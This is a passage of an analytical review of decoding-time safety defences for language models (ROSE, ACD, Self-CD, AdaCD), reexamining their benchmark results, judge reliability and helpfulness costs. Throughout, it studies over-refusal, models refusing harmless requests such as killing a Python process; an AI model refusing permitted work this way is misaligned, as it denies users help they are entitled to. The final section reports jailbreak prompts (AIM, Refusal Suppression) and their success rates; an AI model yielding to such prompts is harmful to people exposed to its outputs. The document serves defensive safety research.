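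In nine of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one handwritten contrast beat ACD, but never by more than three responses in a hundred. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. ACD's lead was smallest on Malicious Instruct and Beaver Test, at just under four points on both. On Beaver Test, ACD did slightly worse than the opposite-prompt contrast for Llama-2-uncensored and Guanaco-7B.

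ChatGPT wrote both the training requests and the HarmfulQA questions, so ACD might have learned to recognise ChatGPT's idea of a harmful question. The scores don't support this, because ACD's average lead over the better handwritten contrast was the same on HarmfulQA and AdvBench, at 7.7 points.

ChatGPT also labelled the refusals used to train ACD's prompts, then graded the results by a rule that counts any refusal as a pass. ACD is therefore trained for almost exactly the behaviour that scores well on the test. Some of its lead over the handwritten contrasts, which had no such training, may reflect this.

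The refusals in the published examples are readable, and a few show where the prompts came from. Asked for ways to manipulate somebody through touch, Llama-3-uncensored with ACD declined to discuss "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" methods, a list copied word for word from the handwritten safe prompt. Llama-2-uncensored refused to write a letter inciting violence because this would be "illegal and socially unbiased". The safe prompt asks for socially unbiased responses, so the model repeated the phrase but used it to describe a fault. Instructive Decoding's "suitcase" answers were the same kind of mistake. Evidently, about 190 small adjustments don't erase the Safeguarding Prompt's original text.

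ACD's own developers reported all of these harmless rates. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a later survey of decoding methods, lists ACD among the techniques for improving safety and highlights its use of optimised prompts instead of handwritten templates. *TERM* (2026) compares a new defence with existing ones, but its two decoding baselines are ROSE and Self-CD, a method for reducing over-refusal, rather than ACD. ROSE is easier to reproduce than ACD because it needs only text prompts.

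### Models trained with human feedback

The AAAI version adds a test of two models that Meta trained with RLHF, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three of the five benchmarks.

| Model | Decoding | AdvBench | Malicious Instruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Safe prompt only | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ACD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safe prompt only | 100% | 99% | 100% |
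| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ACD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is marginal, but also write that ACD "consistently provides an increase in safety performance across all benchmarks". No increase was possible in four of the six comparisons. In the other two, with 100 requests per benchmark, ACD prevented three harmful responses in total, which is too few to tell an improvement from luck.

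The result is weak evidence about whether ACD can help a well-trained model, because these requests were too easy. A better test would use requests that such a model still answers harmfully, such as ones with a jailbreak prompt attached. It would also include harmless requests, because a model that already refuses almost every dangerous request can improve little on those but could get much worse on harmless ones. The paper's checks of general ability covered only Guanaco-7B and the two uncensored Llama models, none of which had been through RLHF.

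## Which ingredients produce the safety gain

The safety gain from ROSE and ACD could come from the safety prompt, the subtraction, the bad prompt in the negative run or, in ACD, the training of both prompts. Both research teams attribute much of the gain to the bad prompt, reasoning that the more harmful it makes the model, the more the subtraction should help. Their smaller experiments, which change one ingredient at a time, only partly support this.

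### The safety prompt without a second run

Zhong and colleagues also tested Alpaca-7B with no system prompt. The table compares these scores with those for the reverse prompt, the safety prompt and ROSE.

| Test | Reverse prompt only | No system prompt | Safety prompt only | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 24.0 | 25.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| CValues | 64.1 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| SafetyBench, English | – | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

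On DangerousQA, the model gave 50 harmless answers out of 200 without a system prompt, 138 with the safety prompt and 153 with ROSE. The safety prompt accounts for 44 of the 51.5 percentage points gained, or about 85%, and it doesn't require running the model a second time. On the multiple-choice tests, ROSE's subtraction adds slightly more than the prompt, but neither adds much.

Fifteen extra harmless answers out of 200 could be luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions harmlessly, the standard error (the typical error that comes from having drawn those questions and not others) is

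$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 92% rate on 100 questions, which is typical of ACD's tests, is 2.7 points. A difference between two rates has a larger standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For ROSE's gain of 7.5 points on DangerousQA, it is about 4.4 points, so the gain is only 1.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two. HarmfulQA has almost ten times as many questions, and ROSE's gain of 8.8 points on it is about six standard errors. The HarmfulQA result therefore shows that the subtraction helps Alpaca-7B, which the DangerousQA result alone wouldn't establish.

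(These calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent. Both methods answered the same questions, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller, but computing it would take question-by-question results, which the papers don't give.)

The reverse prompt lowered Alpaca-7B's score surprisingly little compared with using no safety prompt. Replacing the safety prompt with the reverse prompt lowered the score by 45 points, which Zhong and colleagues cite as evidence of how strongly a system prompt sways the model, but removing the safety prompt alone lowered it by 44. Without a safety prompt, the model already gave harmful answers to three quarters of the questions, so telling it to ignore morality and the law could hardly make it worse. The logits may still differ more than the scores do, since the judge saw only the finished answers.

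### Doubling the effect of the safety prompt

Some algebra shows what each ingredient contributes. Let *z*⁰ be the logits without a system prompt, *s* the change that the safety prompt makes to them, and *b* the change that the bad prompt makes. The positive logits are then *z*⁰ + *s* and the negative logits *z*⁰ + *b*. At a contrast weight of 0.5, the subtraction ranks tokens in the same order as

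$$2z^{+} - z^{-} = 2(z^{0}+s) - (z^{0}+b) = z^{0} + 2s - b$$

If the negative run has no system prompt, *b* is zero and the result is *z*⁰ + 2*s*, so the subtraction doubles the effect of the safety prompt. A bad prompt in the negative run adds −*b*, the reverse of that prompt's effect. If the positive run has no safety prompt, any safety gain must come from −*b*. Both *s* and *b* change from token to token, but the identity holds at every step.

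Zhang and colleagues tested nearly all of these combinations on Llama-2-uncensored and Llama-3-uncensored. For Llama-2-uncensored, these are the harmless rates on AdvBench:

| Positive run | Negative run | Harmless rate |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Adversarial Prompt | 18% |
| Handwritten safe prompt | None (ordinary decoding) | 52% |
| Handwritten safe prompt | Adversarial Prompt | 82% |
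| Safeguarding Prompt | No system prompt | 92% |
| Safeguarding Prompt | Adversarial Prompt | 96% |

The first row tests −*b* alone, which barely improves safety. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model is unsafe both without a system prompt and under the Adversarial Prompt, so the two runs differ little. For example, if the model scores "Sure" five points above "Sorry" without a system prompt, the Adversarial Prompt must widen that lead by more than five points for the subtraction to produce a refusal.

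The first and third rows differ only in the safe prompt, which adds 64 points. Replacing it with the learned one adds another 14, or about three standard errors. The last two rows differ in the Adversarial Prompt, and their four-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the other two sets of requests, however, the same change added 15 and 27 points, so AdvBench alone is misleading and the averages over all three sets (300 requests) are a better guide.

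| Negative run | Llama-2, handwritten safe prompt | Llama-2, Safeguarding Prompt | Llama-3, handwritten safe prompt | Llama-3, Safeguarding Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 46.3% | – | 72.3% | – |
| No system prompt | 87.7% | 79.3% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten opposite prompt | 82.3% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 97.7% |
| Adversarial Prompt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |

With the handwritten safe prompt, the entire gain comes from doubling the prompt's effect. Doubling it raised Llama-2-uncensored from 46% to 88%, and both bad prompts scored slightly lower than that, by less than two standard errors. The same is true of Llama-3-uncensored, except that the opposite prompt scored about two standard errors lower.

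The Adversarial Prompt helps only in combination with the Safeguarding Prompt, and the benefit is clear only for Llama-2-uncensored, where it beat the empty negative run by 15 points. For Llama-3-uncensored with a learned positive prompt, the choice of negative run made at most two points' difference. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding attributes the method's strength to a strong contrast between two learned prompts, but its results fit that explanation for only one of the two models tested.

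With an empty negative run, the Safeguarding Prompt did worse on Llama-2-uncensored than the handwritten prompt, with 68% against 91% on HarmfulQA. This is odd, because a learned safe prompt should be more effective than a handwritten one, including when its effect is doubled. The gap is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that training the prompt also changed the model's style. The Safeguarding and Adversarial Prompts were trained on the same responses, so they may share side effects that cancel in the subtraction, much as the comment-section style did in DExperts. An empty negative run would double those side effects instead. This is a guess, and Llama-3-uncensored shows no sign of the problem.

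The dashes in the table mark missing figures for how safe the Safeguarding Prompt makes a model without a second run, which is the result an operator would most want to know. Zhang and colleagues say that the prompt is safer than the handwritten one, but they show its results only in a bar chart, without exact figures. If the Safeguarding Prompt alone came close to 97% on Llama-3-uncensored, it would provide most of ACD's benefit with half the computation.

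### Whether a worse negative prompt helps more

Two groups claim a general rule that prompts that do more harm when the model follows them help more when subtracted. Kim and colleagues compared how much each noisy instruction lowered the Rouge-L score when followed with how much it raised the score when subtracted, and found a strong positive correlation. Zhong and colleagues report the same correlation for reverse prompts on CValues.

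Another experiment by Kim and colleagues fits the rule. They put two worked examples in the positive run's prompt, then also added them to the negative run's. This made the negative run better at the task and subtracting it less useful. When the negative run had no instruction, adding the examples lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score from 47.94 to 46.95, below the 47.63 of ordinary decoding. The 3-billion-parameter model and Alpaca also scored lower, but both stayed above ordinary decoding. A negative run is evidently more useful when it lacks the information that should guide the answer.

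That claim is weaker than the rule, and several results count against the rule. Lengthening the noisy instruction from one random word to 100 cut the 770M model's gain from 0.67 points to 0.25, although the extra words should not make the instruction a better guide to the task. The correlation on CValues also involves very small differences. For Alpaca-7B, subtracting a run with no system prompt gave 71.42 and subtracting the manual reverse prompt gave 72.49, a difference of 18 questions out of 1,712.

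ROSE's results for written answers don't follow the rule either. Across the six combinations of two Alpaca models and three tests, the correlation between the drop under the reverse prompt and the gain from subtracting it is about 0.05. On DangerousQA, Alpaca-7B dropped by 45 points and gained 7.5. On the unsafe part of XSTest, it dropped by only 13.5 and gained 11.5. These results compare different tests and models under one prompt, whereas the plots compare different prompts, so they don't refute the correlation in the plots. Still, an operator can't predict the gain from how badly a model behaves under the reverse prompt.

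Exact wording seems to matter less than the kind of prompt. Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the manual reverse prompt in eight ways and tested each version with Vicuna-7B. All eight beat ordinary decoding, and their scores were close together. However, this test used CValues, where even the choice between a reverse prompt and no prompt makes little difference. It remains open whether wording has as little effect on written refusals. That case is more important because ACD was motivated by the complaint that handwritten prompts give varying results.

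### No system prompt against an opposite one

A null prompt, which leaves the system prompt or the instruction out of the negative run, provides a test of the rule. If harmfulness makes a negative run useful, an opposite prompt should work better than a null prompt, and sometimes it does.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Null | Opposite or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CValues, Alpaca-7B | 68.80 | 71.42 | 72.49 |
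| SafetyBench in Chinese, Alpaca-7B | 56.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| SafetyBench in English, Alpaca-7B | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| ACD's five harm benchmarks, seven models | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| Unnatural Instructions, 770M model | 43.25 | 44.57 | 43.42 |

Averaged over the first three rows, the null prompt scored 60.04, worse than ordinary decoding (61.80) and well below the manual reverse prompt (63.60). The other two reverse prompts, random words (62.57) and word-by-word opposites (63.11), scored between ordinary decoding and the manual prompt. Zhong and colleagues write that all their reverse prompts were consistently and significantly better than ordinary decoding, but on SafetyBench random words did no better than ordinary decoding in Chinese and slightly worse in English.

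In ACD's tests, the null prompt and the opposite prompt performed about equally well. The null prompt led by about one point overall, or 33 of 3,500 responses, and 21 of those 33 came from Bloom-7B's answers to DangerousQA. The opposite prompt scored higher in 16 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the null prompt scored higher in 14, and they tied in five. The paper gives the opposite prompt's average on Malicious Instruct as 0.894, but this looks like a misprint because its seven scores average 0.849. The printed figure puts the opposite prompt ahead of the null prompt's 0.879, when it was actually behind. The error is in both the June 2024 version and the conference proceedings.

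The last row comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested the 770M model on 10,000 items from Unnatural Instructions, a dataset that a language model wrote from 15 examples. The opposite instruction gained almost nothing on this dataset, although it had been the best for all four models in their main experiment. The null version also beat it, by 38.75 to 37.79, when Alpaca had two worked examples in its prompt.

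None of the three groups explains the disagreement. What follows is inference from their figures.

The format of the test probably matters. On SafetyBench's English multiple-choice questions, Alpaca-7B scores about the same without a system prompt (59.9%) as with one (60.2%). Subtracting the unprompted run therefore does little to promote safer options, but it amplifies every incidental effect of putting a paragraph of text before the question, such as a slight preference for one letter. At the weight of 0.7 that ROSE uses for these tests, it amplifies those effects more than threefold. A reverse prompt of similar length and form would have many of the same incidental effects, so they would cancel.

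The random-words prompt, which contains no harmful instructions but has about the same shape as the real system prompt, supports this explanation. It scored higher than the null prompt on SafetyBench, by 2.8 points in Chinese and 4.5 in English, which is most of the gap between the null prompt and the manual reverse prompt. On these tests, the null prompt seems to do worse mainly because it is empty rather than because it is too mild.

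Written answers are different because a weakly trained model complies even without a prompt that encourages it to. Alpaca-7B was about as harmful without a system prompt as under the reverse prompt. If the same is true of the uncensored models, an opposite prompt adds nothing. It may even make the results worse if words such as "unhelpful" make the model refuse more often in the negative run.

If this is right, the null prompt should be a poor choice for a model with thorough safety training. Such a model refuses most dangerous requests even without a system prompt, so the negative run would mostly refuse too, and the subtraction would penalise refusals. The opposite prompt would then work better. ACD's tests can't confirm this, because the two best-trained models in the comparison, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored between 95% and 98% with either prompt.

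### How far to trust the judge

All the harmless rates above depend on ChatGPT's ratings. Zhong and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-3.5 version and checked its ratings in two ways. They had GPT-4 compare the Alpaca models' answers to DangerousQA with and without ROSE, and they had people do the same for Alpaca-7B's answers to the 200 questions. ROSE won both comparisons by margins similar to those from ChatGPT's ratings.

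These checks are reassuring but limited, because they compare pairs of answers and don't test the judge's verdicts on whether a single answer is harmful. Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual answers. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of judge for ACD and describe no check against human raters.

Two judges can count similar numbers of unsafe responses but disagree about which ones are unsafe. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two newer judges, Claude and GPT-4o, labelled the same 250 responses and agreed on 95.2% of them. One called 21 responses unsafe and the other 19. But they disagreed on 12 responses (4.8%), so of the 26 that at least one judge called unsafe, only 14 were called unsafe by both. Agreement between the main judge and human raters was better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure on which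 chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement 1).

The same arithmetic applies to ACD's high scores. When one method scores 97% and another 96%, their order depends on a handful of responses, the ones on which judges are most likely to differ. A 40-point gain is much more reliable, because a judge would have to misjudge a large share of ordinary answers to produce it in error.

Other research gives more reason for caution, especially where two methods produce text in different styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A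 Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers unlike their training data, including answers produced by automated attacks, and found that the judges often did little better than guessing. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem.

The main tests of ROSE and ACD involve no attacks, and most of the responses the judge must recognise are plain refusals, which judges identify well. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), every judge that worked from a written prompt scored above 0.9 at telling refusals from harmful answers. The same judges tended to overrate the harm in empty promises, such as a response that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops.

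The measured gain could be inflated because ACD mostly turns answers into refusals, which are easy to classify, while ordinary decoding leaves many answers that are hard to classify. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the request was for a way to trick somebody into revealing a password. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3-uncensored described four well-known techniques, such as phishing, and then explained how to protect oneself against them. With ACD, it apologised and said it was programmed to give "socially acceptable responses". Zhao and colleagues present the first answer as a failure, though much of it could have come from a company's security training. If ChatGPT classified many such answers as harmful, the score for ordinary decoding is too low and the improvement is overstated.

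Tests by other researchers are therefore valuable, even when they don't separate the ingredients. *AdaSteer* found uneven results for ROSE on newer models. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) studied how training a model to play characters weakens its safety. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, ROSE gave the best safety of the methods compared, returning the model to about its level before the role-play training. However, the model also lost about half of its improvement in role-play.

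## What happens to helpfulness and to harmless requests

The safety results for ROSE and ACD mean little without a measure of how well the models still answer ordinary questions. A program that answered every message with an apology would have a harmless rate of 100%.

Subtraction could make a model less useful in three ways. The model could lose knowledge or skill and get more exam questions wrong, it could keep its knowledge but write worse answers, or it could start refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). A test for one of these problems can easily miss the others. For example, a model can do well in an exam and still refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

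### How a reverse prompt can damage a useful answer

Knowledge is probably the hardest of these to lose. Suppose the right answer to an exam question leads by 3 points in the positive run. The negative run uses the same model, so it probably favours the same answer. If the lead there is also 3 points, a contrast weight of 0.7 cuts the final lead to 0.9, and the answer stays the same. The answer changes only if the right answer leads by more than 4.3 points in the negative run, which would require the bad prompt to give it a larger lead than the good prompt does.

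ROSE is more likely to make written answers less helpful. Its reverse prompt tells the model to answer everything, including harmless requests like soup recipes, so subtracting the prompt's effect also lowers the scores of tokens that begin a useful reply. If those scores fall far enough, the model refuses. But the same prompt also describes the assistant as unhelpful and disrespectful, and subtracting that description's effect should improve the answers. We would have to test which effect is larger.

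### ROSE on exam questions and ordinary instructions

Zhong and colleagues used MMLU and AlpacaEval to check for side effects on two models without RLHF. The MMLU score is the percentage of exam questions the model got right. AlpacaEval is a set of 804 ordinary instructions, and its score is the percentage of the model's answers that ChatGPT preferred to an opponent's.

| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | ROSE | Change |
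|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | MMLU | 47.7 | 47.9 | +0.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | MMLU | 43.8 | 43.9 | +0.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.27 | 43.23 | +5.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | AlpacaEval | 48.20 | 52.80 | +4.60 |

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the gains amount to about 28 and 14 questions, well within what chance could produce. With this many questions, a loss of much more than a point would probably have been visible, so the results are good evidence that ROSE does little damage to knowledge. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as programming or long calculations, where one bad token among hundreds can spoil the answer. Neither the ROSE paper nor the ACD paper reports results on such tasks.

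The AlpacaEval gains are more surprising. Each score must be a win rate against a third set of answers, because Vicuna's two scores add up to 101, and the win rates of two methods compared directly can't total more than 100. Zhong and colleagues don't say where those answers came from, but the most likely source is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that was AlpacaEval's usual opponent at the time. Alpaca's gain is about 2.4 standard errors and Vicuna's about 1.8, so at least Alpaca's is probably real.

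Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the reverse prompt also brings out undesirable answers to ordinary instructions, so suppressing those answers improves the result. This fits the wording of the two prompts, which call for different levels of helpfulness as well as safety. Part of the gain could also come from longer answers. ChatGPT, which judged the answers, was told to ignore length but consider depth and detail, and a judge may not be able to separate these from length.

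These results are weak evidence that ROSE generally improves ordinary answers, because both models were small and had little safety training, and AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests that models have little reason to refuse. In *Beware of Your Po!*, ROSE erased about half of a model's improvement in role-play, so the subtraction evidently removed something that users wanted, possibly because staying in character is a form of obedience and the reverse prompt instructs the model to be obedient.

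### ACD on 100 instructions

The ACD paper also used AlpacaEval, but with 100 instructions and two named comparison models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. ChatGPT picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 also judged whether answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were true.

| Model | Decoding | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins against GPT-4 | True answers |
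|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | Safe prompt only | 83% | 13% | 53% |
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | ACD | 83% | 20% | 53% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | Safe prompt only | 88% | 12% | 56% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | ACD | 89% | 14% | 56% |
| Guanaco-7B | Safe prompt only | 92% | 29% | 47% |
| Guanaco-7B | ACD | 85% | 26% | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues report average changes of −2.0, +1.6 and −0.6 points, though the second should be +2.0 based on their own scores. They conclude that ACD has no significant effect on general tasks.

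The data are compatible with that, but also with a moderate loss. Guanaco's fall from 92% to 85% is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not clear evidence of harm. But Guanaco got slightly worse on all three measures, and it is the only one of the three models whose training did not deliberately leave out safety examples. With 100 instructions and win rates in the eighties, a difference has to be about 10 points before it stands out from chance, so a method that spoiled one answer in twenty would usually go undetected.

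Zhao and colleagues print two harmless requests with their answers, one for help with handwriting and one about why chameleons change colour. With ACD, both uncensored Llama models answered both requests, at about the same length as without it. Some answers included odd details, as when Llama-2 suggested checking one's handwriting in a mirror and Llama-3 listed "sexual dimorphism", a difference between males and females, as one reason why a chameleon changes colour. Two examples are too few to show whether the subtraction caused such slips. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between safety and performance may be worse in some edge cases.

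### The missing test of over-refusal

Requests about handwriting or chameleons don't test over-refusal, because they don't resemble anything a safety-trained model learns to refuse. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as the 250 in XSTest. Zhong and colleagues list these among their data but report results only for XSTest's unsafe requests, where ROSE raised the refusal rate. Without the refusal rate on the harmless requests, readers can't tell how much of that increase was specific to unsafe ones.

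Neither version of the ACD paper includes an over-refusal benchmark, so the paper doesn't show how well the ordinary-response term in the training loss prevents refusals of harmless requests. When comparing ACD with safety tuning, Zhang and colleagues explain that safety tuning needs ordinary instructions in its training data so that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests, and that including them limits how safe the model becomes. They don't test whether ACD has the same tradeoff.

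The harmless rate cannot reveal over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless request is safe content, so a judge that checks for harm will correctly pass it and miss the mistake. On fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than a simple search for refusal phrases did.

More recent work reports the two error rates together. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), one model trained to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 9.2% of the safe ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Counting indirect refusals would matter for ACD, because some of its published refusals lecture the user without openly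 declining.

How often a model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary decoding refused 5.2% of XSTest's harmless requests but 67.2% of OR-Bench's. A method that looks selective on XSTest could therefore refuse too many harmless requests on OR-Bench to be of much use.

Newer open models still refuse some harmless requests and answer some unsafe ones. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B under greedy decoding answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless requests and refused 86.5% of its unsafe ones. It answered only 69% of the harmless requests in another benchmark. A method that pushes the model towards refusal on every request could prevent some of the remaining unsafe answers, but the model already refuses a fair number of harmless requests.

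### What a safety prompt does to a harmless request

ROSE and ACD amplify the effect of a safety prompt, so how they change responses to harmless requests depends partly on how the prompt itself changes those responses. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the prompt's effect using the same Llama 2 safety prompt as ROSE.

Shi and colleagues first tested how easily an alarming word triggers a refusal. The seven models they tested did not refuse any of a set of ordinary factual questions. The researchers then replaced a random word in each question with a variable named after something bad, such as "[unethical]", and defined the variable so that the question kept its meaning. All three sizes of Llama-2-chat refused every altered question, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 10%.

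To find out why, they asked Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B to classify requests as safe or unsafe and estimated how much each word contributed to the classification. The word "kill" contributed about as much when the user wanted to kill a Python process as when the user wanted to kill a person. Adding the safety prompt increased the word's contribution in every layer. The prompt apparently made the models more sensitive to alarming words without improving their understanding of the request.

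Shi and colleagues also measured the perplexity of five stock refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that", as replies to XSTest's harmless requests. Adding the safety prompt lowered it from 83.0 to 21.9 for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 35.9 to 26.8 for Vicuna-7B. For Llama-2, this means each token of a mistaken refusal became nearly four times as likely on average.

### Self-CD, the same arithmetic in the other direction

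Shi and colleagues used this finding to reduce refusals. Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), also runs one model twice at each step, once with the safety prompt and once with no system prompt. It subtracts the second set of scores from the first to isolate the safety prompt's effect. It then multiplies this difference by a weight and subtracts the result from the scores under the safety prompt. The score for "Sorry" falls the most because the safety prompt had raised it the most.

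In the notation used earlier, *z*⁰ is the logits without a system prompt and *s* is the change that the safety prompt makes. With *w* for Self-CD's weight,

$$z^{\text{Self-CD}} = (z^{0}+s) - w\,s = z^{0} + (1-w)\,s$$

At *w* = 1 the safety prompt's effect cancels out. Above 1 it reverses, so the model behaves as if it had received the opposite of a safety prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend 2.5, which gives *z*⁰ − 1.5*s*. In contrast, one of the baselines in the ACD tests, an empty negative run at a contrast weight of 0.5, doubles the safety prompt's effect, giving *z*⁰ + 2*s*.

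Their experiments with different weights show how the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests follows the dial.

| Weight *w* | Multiple of the safety prompt's effect | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (safety prompt alone) | 1 | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| 1 (no system prompt) | 0 | 38.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 27.6% | 2.8% |
| 2 | −1 | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
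| 3 | −2 | 17.2% | 6.4% |

With the safety prompt at normal strength, Llama-2-7B-chat refused more than half of the harmless requests. Vicuna's refusal rate tripled between half and normal strength. These results suggest considerably more over-refusal at twice the normal strength, but the relation isn't linear and the experiments stop at normal strength, so the size of the increase is unknown. ROSE and ACD also subtract the effect of a bad prompt, which could increase over-refusal or, if ACD's training on safe requests works as intended, reduce it.

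Across eight models, Self-CD cut the average refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests from 37.2% with the safety prompt to 4.8%. Simply removing the safety prompt, which takes no second run, lowered it to 21.1%. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that Shi and colleagues built around alarming words, the rate fell from 28.2% with the safety prompt to 14.4% without it and 6.6% with Self-CD. These averages are calculated from the individual models' scores because the paper's text and table give different averages. The XSTest result probably slightly overstates Self-CD's benefit, because Shi and colleagues chose the weight of 2.5 using the same requests.

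### The price of fewer refusals

Shi and colleagues report that answers with Self-CD were almost as safe as those without it, both on XSTest's unsafe requests and on a set of hateful statements. *Please refuse to answer me!* repeated the test on three newer models and two more benchmarks and found a less favourable result. The table gives the average refusal rates on three sets of harmless requests and three sets of malicious ones.

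| Model | Harmless, ordinary decoding | Harmless, Self-CD | Malicious, ordinary decoding | Malicious, Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 19.9% | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.2% | 36.5% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 8.7% | 99.4% | 93.4% |

On Gemma-2 and Qwen3, Self-CD reduced correct refusals by about as many percentage points as it reduced mistaken ones. The two studies agree more than they appear to, because correct refusals of XSTest's unsafe requests fell by at most 2 points in both. The large drops, of 10 to 14 points, were on JailbreakBench, a set of malicious requests that Shi and colleagues had not used.

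Self-CD also made ordinary answers worse. On Just-Eval, a set of general requests that GPT-4 graded on a five-point scale, the average grade fell from 4.43 to 3.88, and the helpfulness grade from 4.75 to 3.63. ROSE, by contrast, improved results on AlpacaEval. The safety prompt includes an instruction to be helpful as well as safe, so amplifying its effect, as ROSE does, should make the model more helpful, and reversing it, as Self-CD does, should make it less helpful. This may explain both results, though they come from different models and tests.

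### One dial for two kinds of request

A fixed contrast treats a request for a bomb and a question about a video game the same way. *Please refuse to answer me!* measured the drawbacks of this. It found the tokens that favour refusal by comparing a run under the system prompt in its title with a run under no system prompt, then pushed every answer towards or away from those tokens. The results are averages over the same three models.

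| Push | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always towards refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always away from refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Direction chosen at each step | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Pushing towards refusal added 18.5 points of over-refusal and prevented almost no harm, because the models already refused nearly every malicious request. The paper puts ROSE in this category but doesn't test it, and a system prompt that demands refusal is far cruder than ROSE's method. The figures therefore show that over-refusal is a risk, but not how large it is for ROSE. They also apply only to well-trained models. Llama-2-uncensored answered half of the harmful requests in ACD's tests, so for that model the same amount of over-refusal might be worth accepting.

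To handle both harmful and harmless requests better, a method needs some way to tell them apart. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to teach the model the difference by adding a training stage before its safety training. They argue that most earlier remedies for over-refusal also made models less likely to refuse truly harmful content.

*Please refuse to answer me!* proposes AdaCD, the method in the last row of the table, which needs no training. At each of the first few steps, the program finds the top token under the prompt that demands refusal. It checks whether the model with no system prompt also ranks that token first and gives it at least nine tenths as much probability. If so, the model was going to refuse anyway, and the program pushes towards refusal. Otherwise, it pushes away from refusal. When a user asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the game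 *Call of Duty*, the model gave 61% to "I", the start of a refusal, and less than 1% each to "Kill" and "Sure". Removing the refusal tokens left "Kill" with 90% and "Sure" with nearly all the rest.

This works because the three models already tended to refuse the right requests. A weakly trained model that tends to comply with a harmful request would fail the agreement check, and AdaCD would then make it even more likely to comply. AdaCD is therefore least suitable for the models that gain most from ROSE and ACD.

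## Jailbreak prompts, rival defences and computing cost

Most of the tests so far use plain harmful requests. An attacker can also add a jailbreak prompt, which is text that makes a safety-trained model comply. The ROSE and ACD papers each include a small test with such prompts, and another group later published a larger one that includes ROSE.

### Fixed jailbreak prompts

Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on Safety-LLaMA and Llama-2-chat, which already handled plain requests well. They put one widely used jailbreak prompt in front of every question from DangerousQA and Do-Not-Answer, and ChatGPT compared the answers with and without ROSE. ROSE won more comparisons than it lost with both models. These results are win rates, so they don't show how often the jailbreak worked with or without ROSE.

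Zhao and colleagues did measure this for ACD. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct harmful requests from AdvBench with one of two published jailbreak prompts attached. The attack success rate below covers only the requests that the model handled safely without the jailbreak, and is the share of these that it answered harmfully with it.

| Jailbreak prompt | Measure | Ordinary decoding | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
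| AIM | Harmless rate | 21% | 75% |
| AIM | Attack success rate | 78% | 23% |
| Refusal Suppression | Harmless rate | 44% | 96% |
| Refusal Suppression | Attack success rate | 41% | 2% |

These gains are far larger than Mistral's gain on plain requests, where it had little room to improve. But with AIM attached, a quarter of the requests still got a harmful answer under ACD.

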